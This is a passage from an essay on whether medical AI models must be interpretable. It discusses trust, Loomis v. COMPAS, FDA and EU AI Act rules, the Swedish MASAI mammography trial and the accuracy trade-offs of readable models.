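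Inspectors can reduce this risk by reporting what they found along with their approval. The clinicians whom Mingels and Penders discuss cared less about technical transparency than about knowing how to act on a system's output, while the AI experts focused on technical details and performance figures. Approval alone implies that doctors can trust the model for every patient. If inspectors also warn doctors not to use the score to send home patients with asthma, doctors know when to distrust its output and can follow the warning without having seen the model.

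## What a position of trust demands

The fourth premise is that a position of trust makes inspection worthwhile. In such a position, nobody can check the answers in time, the harm falls on someone other than the user, the system's authority discourages dissent, and somebody has a duty to answer for the decision. Some of these conditions are reasons to inspect the system, while others require only that it be nearly always right.

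### What each part calls for

A doctor who has no time to check a program's diagnosis needs it to be right, and knowing how the program reached it is no substitute. A hospital can get evidence of a program's reliability in advance by testing how often it is right, as long as somebody eventually learns the true answers. This was possible for Xcyt, because pathologists later examined the tissue, but not for the pneumonia model, because nobody knew how the asthmatic patients would have fared at home. When nobody can ever check the answers, inspection is one of the few sources of evidence left.

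A doctor who sends a patient home on a program's advice may never hear that the patient died in another hospital, whereas people who lose their own money on a bad tip soon stop listening to whoever gave it. That missing feedback is a reason to demand strong evidence before anyone uses the program and to keep counting errors afterwards, but tests could provide that evidence without inspection. The case for inspection is stronger when most of the harm falls on one small group, such as asthmatic patients, who gain nothing when the program is right about everyone else.

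Authority is a harder problem. In *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley argues, following others, that doctors will have an obligation to defer to programs that outperform them. Suppose a program answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, a doctor does so with probability d, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the program is

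p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + d(1 − p)]

If the program is right 95% of the time and the doctor 85%, the program has a 77% chance of being right when they disagree. A doctor who knows only those two accuracy figures should always defer to the program. But if the doctor also knows that the program is right about only 60% of patients with asthma, the chance falls to 21% for those patients, and the doctor should overrule it. To judge when to overrule a program, a doctor needs to know where it fails. Inspection can show this, and so can a record of results for similar patients, if anyone has been able to count the errors.

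The most direct need for reasons comes from having to answer for a decision. A hospital can fairly tell a patient that it uses a program because the program is usually right, but that doesn't answer someone who asks why the hospital sent their father home when he had asthma. To answer that, somebody has to know how asthma affected the model's prediction.

### A spell checker, a blood analyser, an autopilot and a consultant

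| | Can the user check in time? | Who bears the harm? | Is it easy to disagree? | Who answers for errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell checker | Yes, at a glance | Mostly the writer | Yes | The writer |
| Blood analyser | Only by repeating the test | The patient | No | The laboratory and the doctor |
| Autopilot | Sometimes, from other instruments | Passengers and crew | Yes, pilots can switch it off | The captain, the airline and the manufacturer |
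| Consultant physician | Rarely | The patient | Not for the patient | The consultant and the hospital |

A spell checker holds no position of trust, and nobody minds that most writers don't know how it works. The blood analyser is a harder case for Craven, because it has all four parts of a position of trust and doctors still act on its potassium readings without asking how it produced them. They can do this because a laboratory can test the machine on a sample with a known potassium level. The engineers who built it know how it works, so someone has inspected it. The doctor also has to decide what to do about a potassium reading, whereas a program's recommendation to send a patient home already settles much of that decision.

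Time pressure on a system's users is a reason for someone else to inspect the system beforehand. A pilot cannot study an autopilot's design during a landing, so engineers have to study it before the aircraft carries passengers. The pilot mainly needs to know when to take over.

Nobody can inspect a consultant's brain to see how they reached a diagnosis, and the reasons they give may partly be afterthoughts. Patients accept this because they can question the consultant, who may notice if something about their case is unusual, and who may lose their licence if they are negligent. A learned model offers none of these protections by itself.

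The time needed to inspect a model is one consideration in deciding whether a position of trust justifies inspection. Reading the 56 terms of the pneumonia GA²M would take about an hour, at a minute per term. Suppose a group of hospitals treats 10,000 pneumonia patients, 300 of whom have asthma, and that sending the patients with asthma home causes 14 extra deaths per 100. An hour of reading could then prevent 42 deaths.

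Giving up accuracy to get a readable model is harder to justify. If the readable model is one percentage point less accurate, it makes 100 more errors among those 10,000 patients. If one opaque model in five hides a fault as bad as the asthma one, and a reader would always find such a fault in a readable model, the readable model prevents 8.4 deaths on average. It is then safer only if fewer than about 8 of the 100 extra errors are fatal. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a position of trust easily justifies reading a model that is already readable, yet doesn't settle whether to require one.

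### Trusting and relying

Many philosophers think that trusting someone involves more than relying on them. Hatherley illustrates this by contrasting two people. Stan, a burglar, has watched a homeowner leave at nine and return at seven every Monday for a month, and relies on the homeowner to do the same next Monday. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, expects help from the doctor who has treated him for 15 years. Both are confident about what another person will do, but only Brendan trusts that person.

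Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in 1986 by saying that trust depends on another person's "good will toward one, as distinct from their dependable habits". Russell Hardin held that when you trust someone, you believe they take your interests into account because those interests are yours. He would not trust a "fully programmed automaton", even one built to serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. On another account, relying on people means predicting what they will do, while trusting them means judging that they ought to do it, so a trusted person who lets someone down is open to blame.

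Hatherley argues that AI systems cannot be trusted on any of these accounts, because they have no motives and cannot bear blame. People can only rely on them, as they rely on the sun to rise in the east. By this standard, people can rely on the spell checker, the analyser and the autopilot, but can trust only the consultant. A diagnostic program, by the same standard, cannot strictly hold a position of trust.

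At first this seems to weaken the case for inspection. If people can only rely on a program, they need it to be reliable, and good tests might be enough to show that. Lipton argued similarly in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model should deserve it. Craven's claim that inspection gives users confidence still holds after the change of wording, but inspection becomes just one kind of evidence about reliability.

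The philosophical argument also moves the position of trust to the people behind the program, which supports Craven. Patients trust the doctor who uses the program, the hospital that bought it and, less directly, its developers. These people can have good will and can fail in their obligations. A developer who could have read the pneumonia graphs in an hour and didn't bother has let patients down in a way that the model cannot. A conscientious person in that position would inspect the model, at least when doing so takes little effort and could reveal a serious danger.

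Hatherley worries most about programs that stop being tools. A patient whose doctor uses a stethoscope still trusts the doctor's judgment, but if the doctor merely passes on a program's answer, the patient's trust no longer has a suitable object. Hatherley deliberately discusses only trust between individuals, though trust in institutions may matter more in a hospital. The Dutch clinicians whose interviews Mingels and Penders reanalysed mostly left such matters to institutions, but they also developed informal expertise by experimenting with the systems, a modest kind of inspection that nobody had formally asked of them.

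### Reasons, objections and blame

Clinicians seem to want explanations for purposes other than deciding whether to trust a program. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez surveyed 41 health professionals for *Towards HCXAI*. The respondents ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as influences on their trust, but still consistently asked for explanations. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) report that 88% of 33 physicians thought it important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Both surveys are small, but clinicians' duty to answer for their decisions would explain why they hold both views. A doctor who trusts a program because of its test results might still need to explain the diagnosis to the patient.

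Mansi and Riedl (2025) write in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* that physicians are ethically, professionally and legally responsible for patient outcomes, and so protect patients from a program's harmful decisions. To do this, they need to know about the program as a whole as well as its reasons in a particular case. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes a study by Cai and colleagues of AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis, in which pathologists wanted to know about the tool's general properties as well as its accuracy.

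Patients have a right to know facts that would affect a reasonable person's decision to accept treatment. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that these facts include whether an AI system materially shaped the diagnosis. Courts already treat it as relevant when a different surgeon operates or a trainee takes part. The note's proposed rule would require doctors to acknowledge the AI's role but not to explain how the AI works.

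This is probably enough for many decisions. People consent to surgery without knowing how the laboratory tested their blood. But a patient deciding whether to go home with pneumonia has to weigh a risk, and "the program rates your risk as low" leaves out that asthma helped lower the rating. A patient who knew that could ask why asthma would make pneumonia less dangerous. Many patients may expect their doctor to ask such questions for them. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports that most Americans accept AI's involvement in their care as long as humans oversee it.

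Doctors and patients also differ in the kinds of explanation they like. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presented clinical scenarios to physicians and to people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with *counterfactual* explanations, which describe how the answer would have changed if the facts had differed. *Imaginative Thought* gives the example of a bank customer who learns that asking for $2,000 less would have secured the loan. A patient might learn that the program would have advised going home if their blood oxygen had been a little higher.

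The preference makes sense, because a counterfactual shows a patient which fact to dispute. A physician choosing a treatment has more use for causes. But people's satisfaction with an explanation is weak evidence of what anyone owes them, and a model trained on records may not have learned any causes. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a hypothetical tool that gives low blood pressure as the main reason a program predicts that a patient is at risk of sepsis. The clinician will naturally conclude that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure, though the program may have learned only that the two often occur together. Similarly, a patient might take the asthma term to mean that asthma protects people.

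Someone may also have to take the blame. Hatherley observes that if an AI system's wrong diagnosis kills a patient, people will look to its designers, the supervising clinician and the hospital. Which of them deserves blame depends largely on what each knew. Suppose an asthmatic patient is sent home on the pneumonia model's recommendation and dies. If the developers saw the asthma graph and said nothing, the fault is mainly theirs. If they warned the hospital and it didn't tell its doctors, the hospital is more to blame, and a doctor who ignored a clear warning has less excuse than either. An inspection report records who knew what. Without one, people have to decide whether someone should have inspected the model, and the doctor who signed the discharge papers is the easiest person to accuse.

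### The sentencing score that Loomis could not examine

The best-known legal dispute over such a system is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates the risk of reoffending on three scales from one to ten. Loomis scored as high-risk on all three. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and gave Loomis consecutive sentences totalling 11 years, six of them in confinement.

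Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighted the facts about a defendant. Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, because he could not check the scores. The court disagreed, reasoning that he could check the report's list of 21 questions and answers, such as the number of times police had arrested him (12), and could argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong.

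This allows a defendant to correct the program's inputs, but not to object to how it uses them. Loomis could have pointed out that he had 11 arrests, but not that COMPAS gave arrests too much weight. The two sides also disagreed about how it used gender. Loomis said that it counted being male as a risk factor, and the state said that it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. Anyone who could read the formula could have settled this. The court approved the use of gender because it made the scores more accurate, without establishing which account was correct.

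Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's offer to submit a brief, over Abrahamson's objection.

The court allowed judges to use COMPAS only within limits. Scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. Judges must give reasons for the sentence other than the scores. Reports must warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, not individuals, that some studies have raised concerns about racial bias, and that nobody has validated COMPAS on offenders in Wisconsin. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges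 may *consider* the scores but may not *rely* on them.

In effect, the court kept COMPAS secret and tried to remove it from its position of trust. That works only if judges can see a high score without relying on it. The judge in the case said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but people are not very good at knowing what influenced them. Wagner and Schlippe tested physicians with false AI diagnoses and found that 50% of participants trusted them, so professional training does not guarantee independent judgment.

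COMPAS was also opaque because its workings were secret, which a court could have addressed. Abrahamson cites a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. A readable alternative may therefore have been available with little or no loss of accuracy.

### Independent review in American law

US medical law makes a similar distinction between using advice and relying on it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced its 2022 guidance on this exemption on 6 January 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports, and issued the current version on 29 January. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software must meet four conditions:

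- It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
- Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

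The last condition requires much less than inspection of the learned model, though it sounds like a legal version of Craven's argument. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected values. A doctor with all this for the pneumonia model could learn that it was built with data from 14,199 hospital patients and had a good AUC, and still know nothing about the asthma rule. The FDA adds that it helps doctors to see how the program applied its logic to a particular patient. That could expose the rule, but only if the display included it and the doctor thought about it.

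The condition also depends on what the software is meant to make possible, not on whether doctors actually review the basis of a recommendation. Experiments on how doctors use explanations are not reassuring. The FDA acknowledges the danger of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, and says some developers may need to test whether users can carry out the review.

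Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the condition, because the FDA thinks doctors are unlikely to have time for a review. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would regulate the same program if it predicted trouble within the next 24 hours. A commentary in the National Law Review warns that "time-critical" could cover many health care settings. The pneumonia model might be a doubtful case, because it uses ordinary findings but doctors would consult it when deciding whether to admit a patient.

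Programs that analyse images fall outside the exemption, however readable they are. Xcyt measured nuclei in a microscope image, so it would count as a device today, even though a doctor can read its formula in minutes. An opaque network that works from typed symptoms might qualify for the exemption with suitable documentation. The rule for laboratory instruments fits the blood analyser better. Software that turns an instrument's signal into a potassium level is a device, but the level itself is ordinary medical information that exempt software can use.

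Software that fails to qualify can still be sold legally, but it remains under FDA oversight and may need clearance or approval before sale. American law therefore allows an opaque image-reading network to hold a position of trust, with the regulator doing some of the checking that the doctor cannot do.

### The European rules and their dates

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires makers to design a system transparently enough that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it properly. Makers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance on particular groups. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 86 gives people a right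 to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions.

A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of these duties. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The dates for Articles 13 and 14 below come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* places medical devices in the later group.

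| Rule | Systems covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Decisions based on most Annex III systems | Apparently 2 August 2026 |

The date for Article 86 is an inference. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is outside the chapter whose duties the amendment delayed. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in that chapter, so it may be unclear until December 2027 whether anyone can use the right Article 86 grants.

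Articles 13 and 14 do not require an interpretable model. A company could probably comply with an opaque network if its instructions gave enough detail about where the network fails and its design let doctors overrule it. Such instructions would help with the problem of authority by giving doctors specific grounds for dissent, but the instructions can only list failures that somebody has found.

Article 86 comes closest to recognising a duty to answer to the person affected, but it applies only to systems listed in Annex III, which covers little of medicine. The list includes emergency triage, so a patient whom a triage program sends to the back of the queue could ask for an explanation. A defendant in Loomis's position probably could too, because the list also includes uses in law enforcement and the courts. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because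 Annex III lists it, so a patient whose cancer an X-ray network misses will usually have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

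## Whether trial evidence can replace inspection

Neither American nor European law requires a hospital to be able to read the program that diagnoses its patients. Some philosophers think the law is right. Doctors use many treatments because trials have shown that they work, even though nobody fully understands them, and trials could justify using a diagnostic program in the same way. If so, reading models may be a poor use of experts' time, and choosing a readable model over a more accurate one could lead to deaths.

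### Aspirin, lithium and the radical mastectomy

The philosopher Alex John London set out this objection in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable. They found no consensus, but London repeatedly appeared in the publications as the leading opponent of the requirement.

London starts with the reasons people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers know how loads act on materials and can calculate the stresses to within a small margin. London argues that most of medicine lacks this kind of knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. When a patient is older or sicker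 than the people in a drug trial, the doctor adjusts the treatment using associations learned from experience, which a colleague can't examine either.

Explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that this was false. Another mistaken theory led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with high-dose chemotherapy and bone marrow transplants. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers had to stop one trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were developing more cancers, and dying more often, than those who did not.

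London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing is better evidence than a plausible explanation. A less accurate model also harms people, because it misses more disease and sends more healthy people for tests. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is "concrete assurance" that other benefits make up for this harm.

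London does not think the asthma rule shows that models need to be readable. The pneumonia model was right about how often asthmatics died under the usual care, and a hospital could properly use it to look for patients who need more than that. The mistake would be to use it for a decision it had not been validated for. London wants regulators to approve a program for particular uses, as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Before approval, developers would test the program on varied populations and run trials that measure patients' health. Hospitals would keep auditing it afterwards.

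Under that rule, no hospital could have used the pneumonia model to send anyone home, so the asthmatics would have been safe at first even if nobody had read the model. But the next step would have been a trial of sending home patients the model rated low-risk, and these would have included the asthmatics unless the researchers knew to leave them out. Reading the model first would have made the trial safer.

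London also warns that people who can read a model are tempted to mistake its associations for causes. The doctors on the pneumonia project avoided this mistake with the asthma rule, but they were in an unusually good position to recognize it.

### A theory of trusting what nobody can read

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) support this outlook with a theory of knowledge they call *computational reliabilism*. It holds that people are justified in believing a program's results if they come from a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody knows how the process works. For example, hospital staff are justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose calculated by a reliable program.

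Somebody still has to show that the program is reliable, and the theory allows four kinds of evidence:

- **Verification and validation** compare the program's output with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis** checks whether results come from real features of the subject or are artefacts of how somebody built the model.
- **A history of use** records where the program has succeeded and failed.
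- **Expert knowledge** covers the judgments of specialists who evaluate the system.

The second item comes close to inspection, and DeGrave and colleagues' experiment with the markers on X-rays is an example of it.

Durán and Jongsma also argue against explanation programs. If nobody can follow the original program, they say, a second program that explains it is usually just as hard to follow. This is a fair criticism of heat maps and SHAP scores, but it doesn't apply to a rule list or a set of graphs, because those involve no second program. Durán and Jongsma say little about models like these, except to wonder whether building them would defeat the purpose of using AI. They also introduce their theory as one that does not require transparency, but later add transparency to their signs of reliability and call it necessary.

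They acknowledge that the theory has limits. A program's reliability depends on where it is used, and they note that IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Trusting a result also doesn't settle what to do about it. If a program correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both can say they are putting safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of the arguments compelling but concentrate on this gap between believing a result and being justified in acting on it.

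### The Swedish screening trial

When London wrote, randomised trials of opaque diagnostic programs were rare. The best evidence for the view now comes from breast screening, especially a Swedish trial called MASAI. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI tested whether an AI program could safely replace part of that work.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The program, Transpara, scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious places on the image. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, so no woman's result depended on the program alone.

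The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors find after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of the last screening. Some grew after the screening, but radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. Interval cancers also tend to be more advanced or aggressive than cancers found at screening. Finding more harmless growths would not reduce the number of interval cancers, so that number is a better test of a program than the number of cancers it detects.

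Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The numbers of women and cancers below come from that paper and from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI support | Standard double reading |
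|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI support found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, with almost no change in false alarms. This is a valuable result for a screening service short of radiologists, and nobody had to explain how the program reached its scores.

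The trial was a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin, here 20%. The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its goal because the upper end of that interval is below 1.20. But the interval also includes 1, so the reduction could be due to chance, and news reports that AI had reduced interval cancers by 12% overstated the result.

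The trial narrowly met its goal. Two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end of the confidence interval past 1.20, by the usual approximation, which reproduces the published interval. Although more than 100,000 women took part, the main conclusion is based on 175 interval cancers.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. Finding more cancers at screening raises this share even if just as many appear later. With 93 interval cancers in the AI group, the share would still have risen to 78.4%. Some of the 76 extra cancers found at screening might never have caused symptoms, so finding them would not have helped the women. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers this unlikely to be the main explanation because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive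 and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds will help to settle the question, because fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group next time if the program found them earlier.

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes, 43 compared with 59 in the group without AI. This is the most encouraging of the detailed comparisons, but Gommers and colleagues present it as descriptive, and a difference of this size could be due to chance.

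### Screening elsewhere

Results from other countries are mostly similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and that slightly fewer women were recalled for more tests with AI. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and false alarms fell by about a third. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the improvement.

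A Spanish study came closer to giving a program a full position of trust. Radiologists did not look at mammograms that the program classed as low-risk, and Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that they read only about a third of the total. According to cancer.fr (2026), the detection rate rose by 15.2%, but the proportion of women called back also rose by 14.8%, and the study's non-inferiority test did not show that this increase was acceptable. Both increases came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, the rates stayed about the same.

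Trials can also test AI in other roles. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of a program that chooses which women should have an extra MRI scan.

A larger trial has just started in England. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. It was recruiting by early December, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). With about six times as many women as MASAI, it could examine some groups that were too small to study in Sweden.

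### The program after the trial

Critics of London's comparison say that a program is less stable than a drug. A lithium tablet has the same chemistry today as in the original trials, and human bodies change slowly, but developers rewrite software every few years and hospitals replace their scanners. Blackman and Veerapen quote a reply to London, according to which moving a learned model to another hospital in the same city can severely affect it. The example in the reply is a program for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the photographs taken in a poorly lit hospital in Thailand.

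MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. The manufacturer released version 2.1 for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final results came out. The company says the new version has a different architecture and was trained on more data. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 mammograms with known outcomes from two Norwegian centres.

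The new version was better overall. Its AUC for cancers found at screening was 0.976, up from 0.949, and it gave its highest score to 93.5% of those cancers, up from 87.1%. But these averages don't show how much individual scores moved up and down.

| Change from version 1.7 to version 2.1 | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Rose to a score of 10 | 58 | 23 |
| Stayed at 10 | 631 | 66 |
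| Fell from 10 to a lower score | 11 | 24 |
| Stayed below 10 | 37 | 87 |

The number of interval cancers with a score of 10 barely changed, from 90 to 89, even though 47 of the 200 cancers had moved into or out of that category. Under the Swedish procedure, a woman whose score falls from 10 to 9 has her images read by one radiologist instead of two. In three of the 11 screening cancers whose scores fell, both human readers had been at least moderately suspicious, so not all of these were borderline cases.

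Larsen and colleagues call the lower scores surprising and find no obvious explanation for why so many other scores rose. They also did not check whether the program had marked different places on the images. Because the network is opaque, its developers can only run it on old cases and count the scores that change. If the model were a sum of graphs, they could compare the old graphs with the new ones and see exactly what had changed.

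Counting outcomes is still very informative. The Norwegian comparison needed no new patients and put nobody at risk, and London's proposal to keep auditing programs would make such comparisons routine. Larsen and colleagues also mention earlier work in which the program marked the correct location of every screening cancer it scored 10. That is reassuring, because a network relying on a token in the corner of the image would presumably mark the wrong place. Program updates are therefore a reason to keep testing, but they are a reason to inspect only if inspection can reveal what the tests miss.

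A second reply concerns London's lithium example. Blackman and Veerapen quote an author who points out that doctors know which facts they weighed when prescribing lithium, and could decide against it for a patient whose age or ethnic group hardly appeared in the trials. But a doctor can be equally cautious about an opaque program, because this requires knowing who was in the trial, not how the program works. MASAI used one make of mammography machine, took place in one country, relied on moderately to highly experienced radiologists and did not record ethnicity. A hospital with different machines or less experienced staff has reason to hesitate whether or not the model it is buying is opaque.

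Rare patients within the trial are a harder problem, because an average can hide their results, as in any other test. A type of tumour that accounts for 2% of cancers would supply only about eight of the 420 cancers in MASAI's AI group, too few to prove much even if researchers counted them separately. England's larger trial will reduce this problem but not remove it.

A drug trial can also miss a side effect that harms one patient in 10,000, and doctors accept that risk because the drug helps many others. London could defend a program that missed all eight tumours in the same way, provided that AI support prevents more deaths than it causes. This argument for using a good opaque program is strong when the alternative is no program, but weaker when the alternative is a readable program that is almost as accurate. With the readable program, the hospital could have had most of the benefit and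 also been able to look for the fault.

### Where readable models cost accuracy

London's charge of lethal prejudice depends on readable models being less accurate. The pneumonia project gives little support for this, since its readable model, made of graphs, did at least as well as the opaque ones in the same comparison. Cynthia Rudin argues that such results should be common. In many problems, a large number of different models nearly match the best achievable accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues' ten retina networks, for example, scored alike. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple.

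The second step is only probable, because a collection of a million near-best models might consist entirely of neural networks. Rudin's argument works best where the features are already meaningful, such as age, blood pressure and past illnesses, because a short formula can use them directly. It also works best where the outcome is partly unpredictable, because a more complex model can't be much more accurate there.

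Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, also report Rudin's argument that readability can raise accuracy, because people who can read a model see what is wrong with the data, fix it and train a better model. Rudin would allow opaque models in high-stakes decisions only after somebody has shown that no readable model does as well. London instead puts the burden of proof on those who would require readable models.

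Genetic data is a harder test because there are thousands of features. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, describe models that sort genes into known biological pathways and measure how similar two patients are on each pathway. The model then combines the measurements:

K(patient 1, patient 2) = β₁K₁ + β₂K₂ + … + βₘKₘ

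Here each K is the similarity on one pathway, and each β is the weight the model learned for it. Most weights can be zero, which leaves a short list of pathways. Bektaş and Gönen report that one such model predicted tumour volume at least as accurately as a random forest and other methods while using far fewer features, and that another matched the best available accuracy on cancer data from thousands of patients.

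The model is less readable because its weights cannot be negative. An inspector can see that a pathway matters but not whether it raises or lowers the risk. An asthma rule hidden in such a model would appear as "asthma matters", which no doctor would question. Bektaş and Gönen acknowledge that the simplest readable models, such as short scoring systems, may lack accuracy on complex data.

Interpretable models are harder still to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Breast imaging provides two fair tests, both from teams that include Rudin. Mirai is an opaque network that predicts from a mammogram whether a woman will develop breast cancer in the next few years. AsymMirai, published in 2024, keeps the first part of Mirai but replaces the rest with a comparison between the left and right breasts, so a radiologist can see which difference raised the predicted risk.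 AsymMirai's AUC was 0.79 for cancers within one year and 0.66 for cancers within five years, compared with 0.84 and 0.71 for Mirai. For the one-year prediction, the simpler model lost about a seventh of Mirai's advantage over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5.

IAIA-BL, a 2021 model, classifies the edge of a breast mass by comparing it with examples from its training. Its designers found that it classified these edges no less accurately than an opaque network trained on the same images. This is encouraging, but classifying the edge of a mass that someone has already found is a narrower task than screening a whole mammogram.

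Neither model is fully readable, because in both a neural network turns the pixels into numbers before the comparison starts. A radiologist has to trust that two patches the network treats as similar are similar in a way that matters. Yang and colleagues' concept model had the same problem with its named signs.

In a study of Norwegian mammograms, Larsen and colleagues compare the new version of Transpara, with an AUC of 0.928, with two other commercial programs (0.928 and 0.921) and one built from Norwegian data (0.925). They suggest that AI working alone may have reached a ceiling. Rudin would expect a readable model to exist here, because several different models score almost exactly alike. But all four come from a field dominated by neural networks, so their similar scores don't show that a readable model could match them.

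The argument has the least support for text. A list of words with a weight for each is easy to read, but it is poor at distinguishing "no sign of pneumonia" from "signs of pneumonia". Large language models handle such differences easily, but they are opaque. A hospital that insists on a readable model for interpreting doctors' notes would probably lose a lot of accuracy, so London's objection is strong there. For a table of ordinary clinical measurements, however, a developer who offers only an opaque model should at least have tried a readable one.

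### When the less accurate model helps more

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that a readable model may be better for patients even if it is somewhat less accurate, because a program helps only through what doctors do with it. Doctors may ignore a program they can't understand. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a program's advice even when following it would give better results. Research suggests that this is especially common among experts, among people who have seen the program make a mistake, and among people who find the program opaque. Even if doctors' preference for readable programs is only a prejudice, a designer who wants them to use the program has a reason to respect it.

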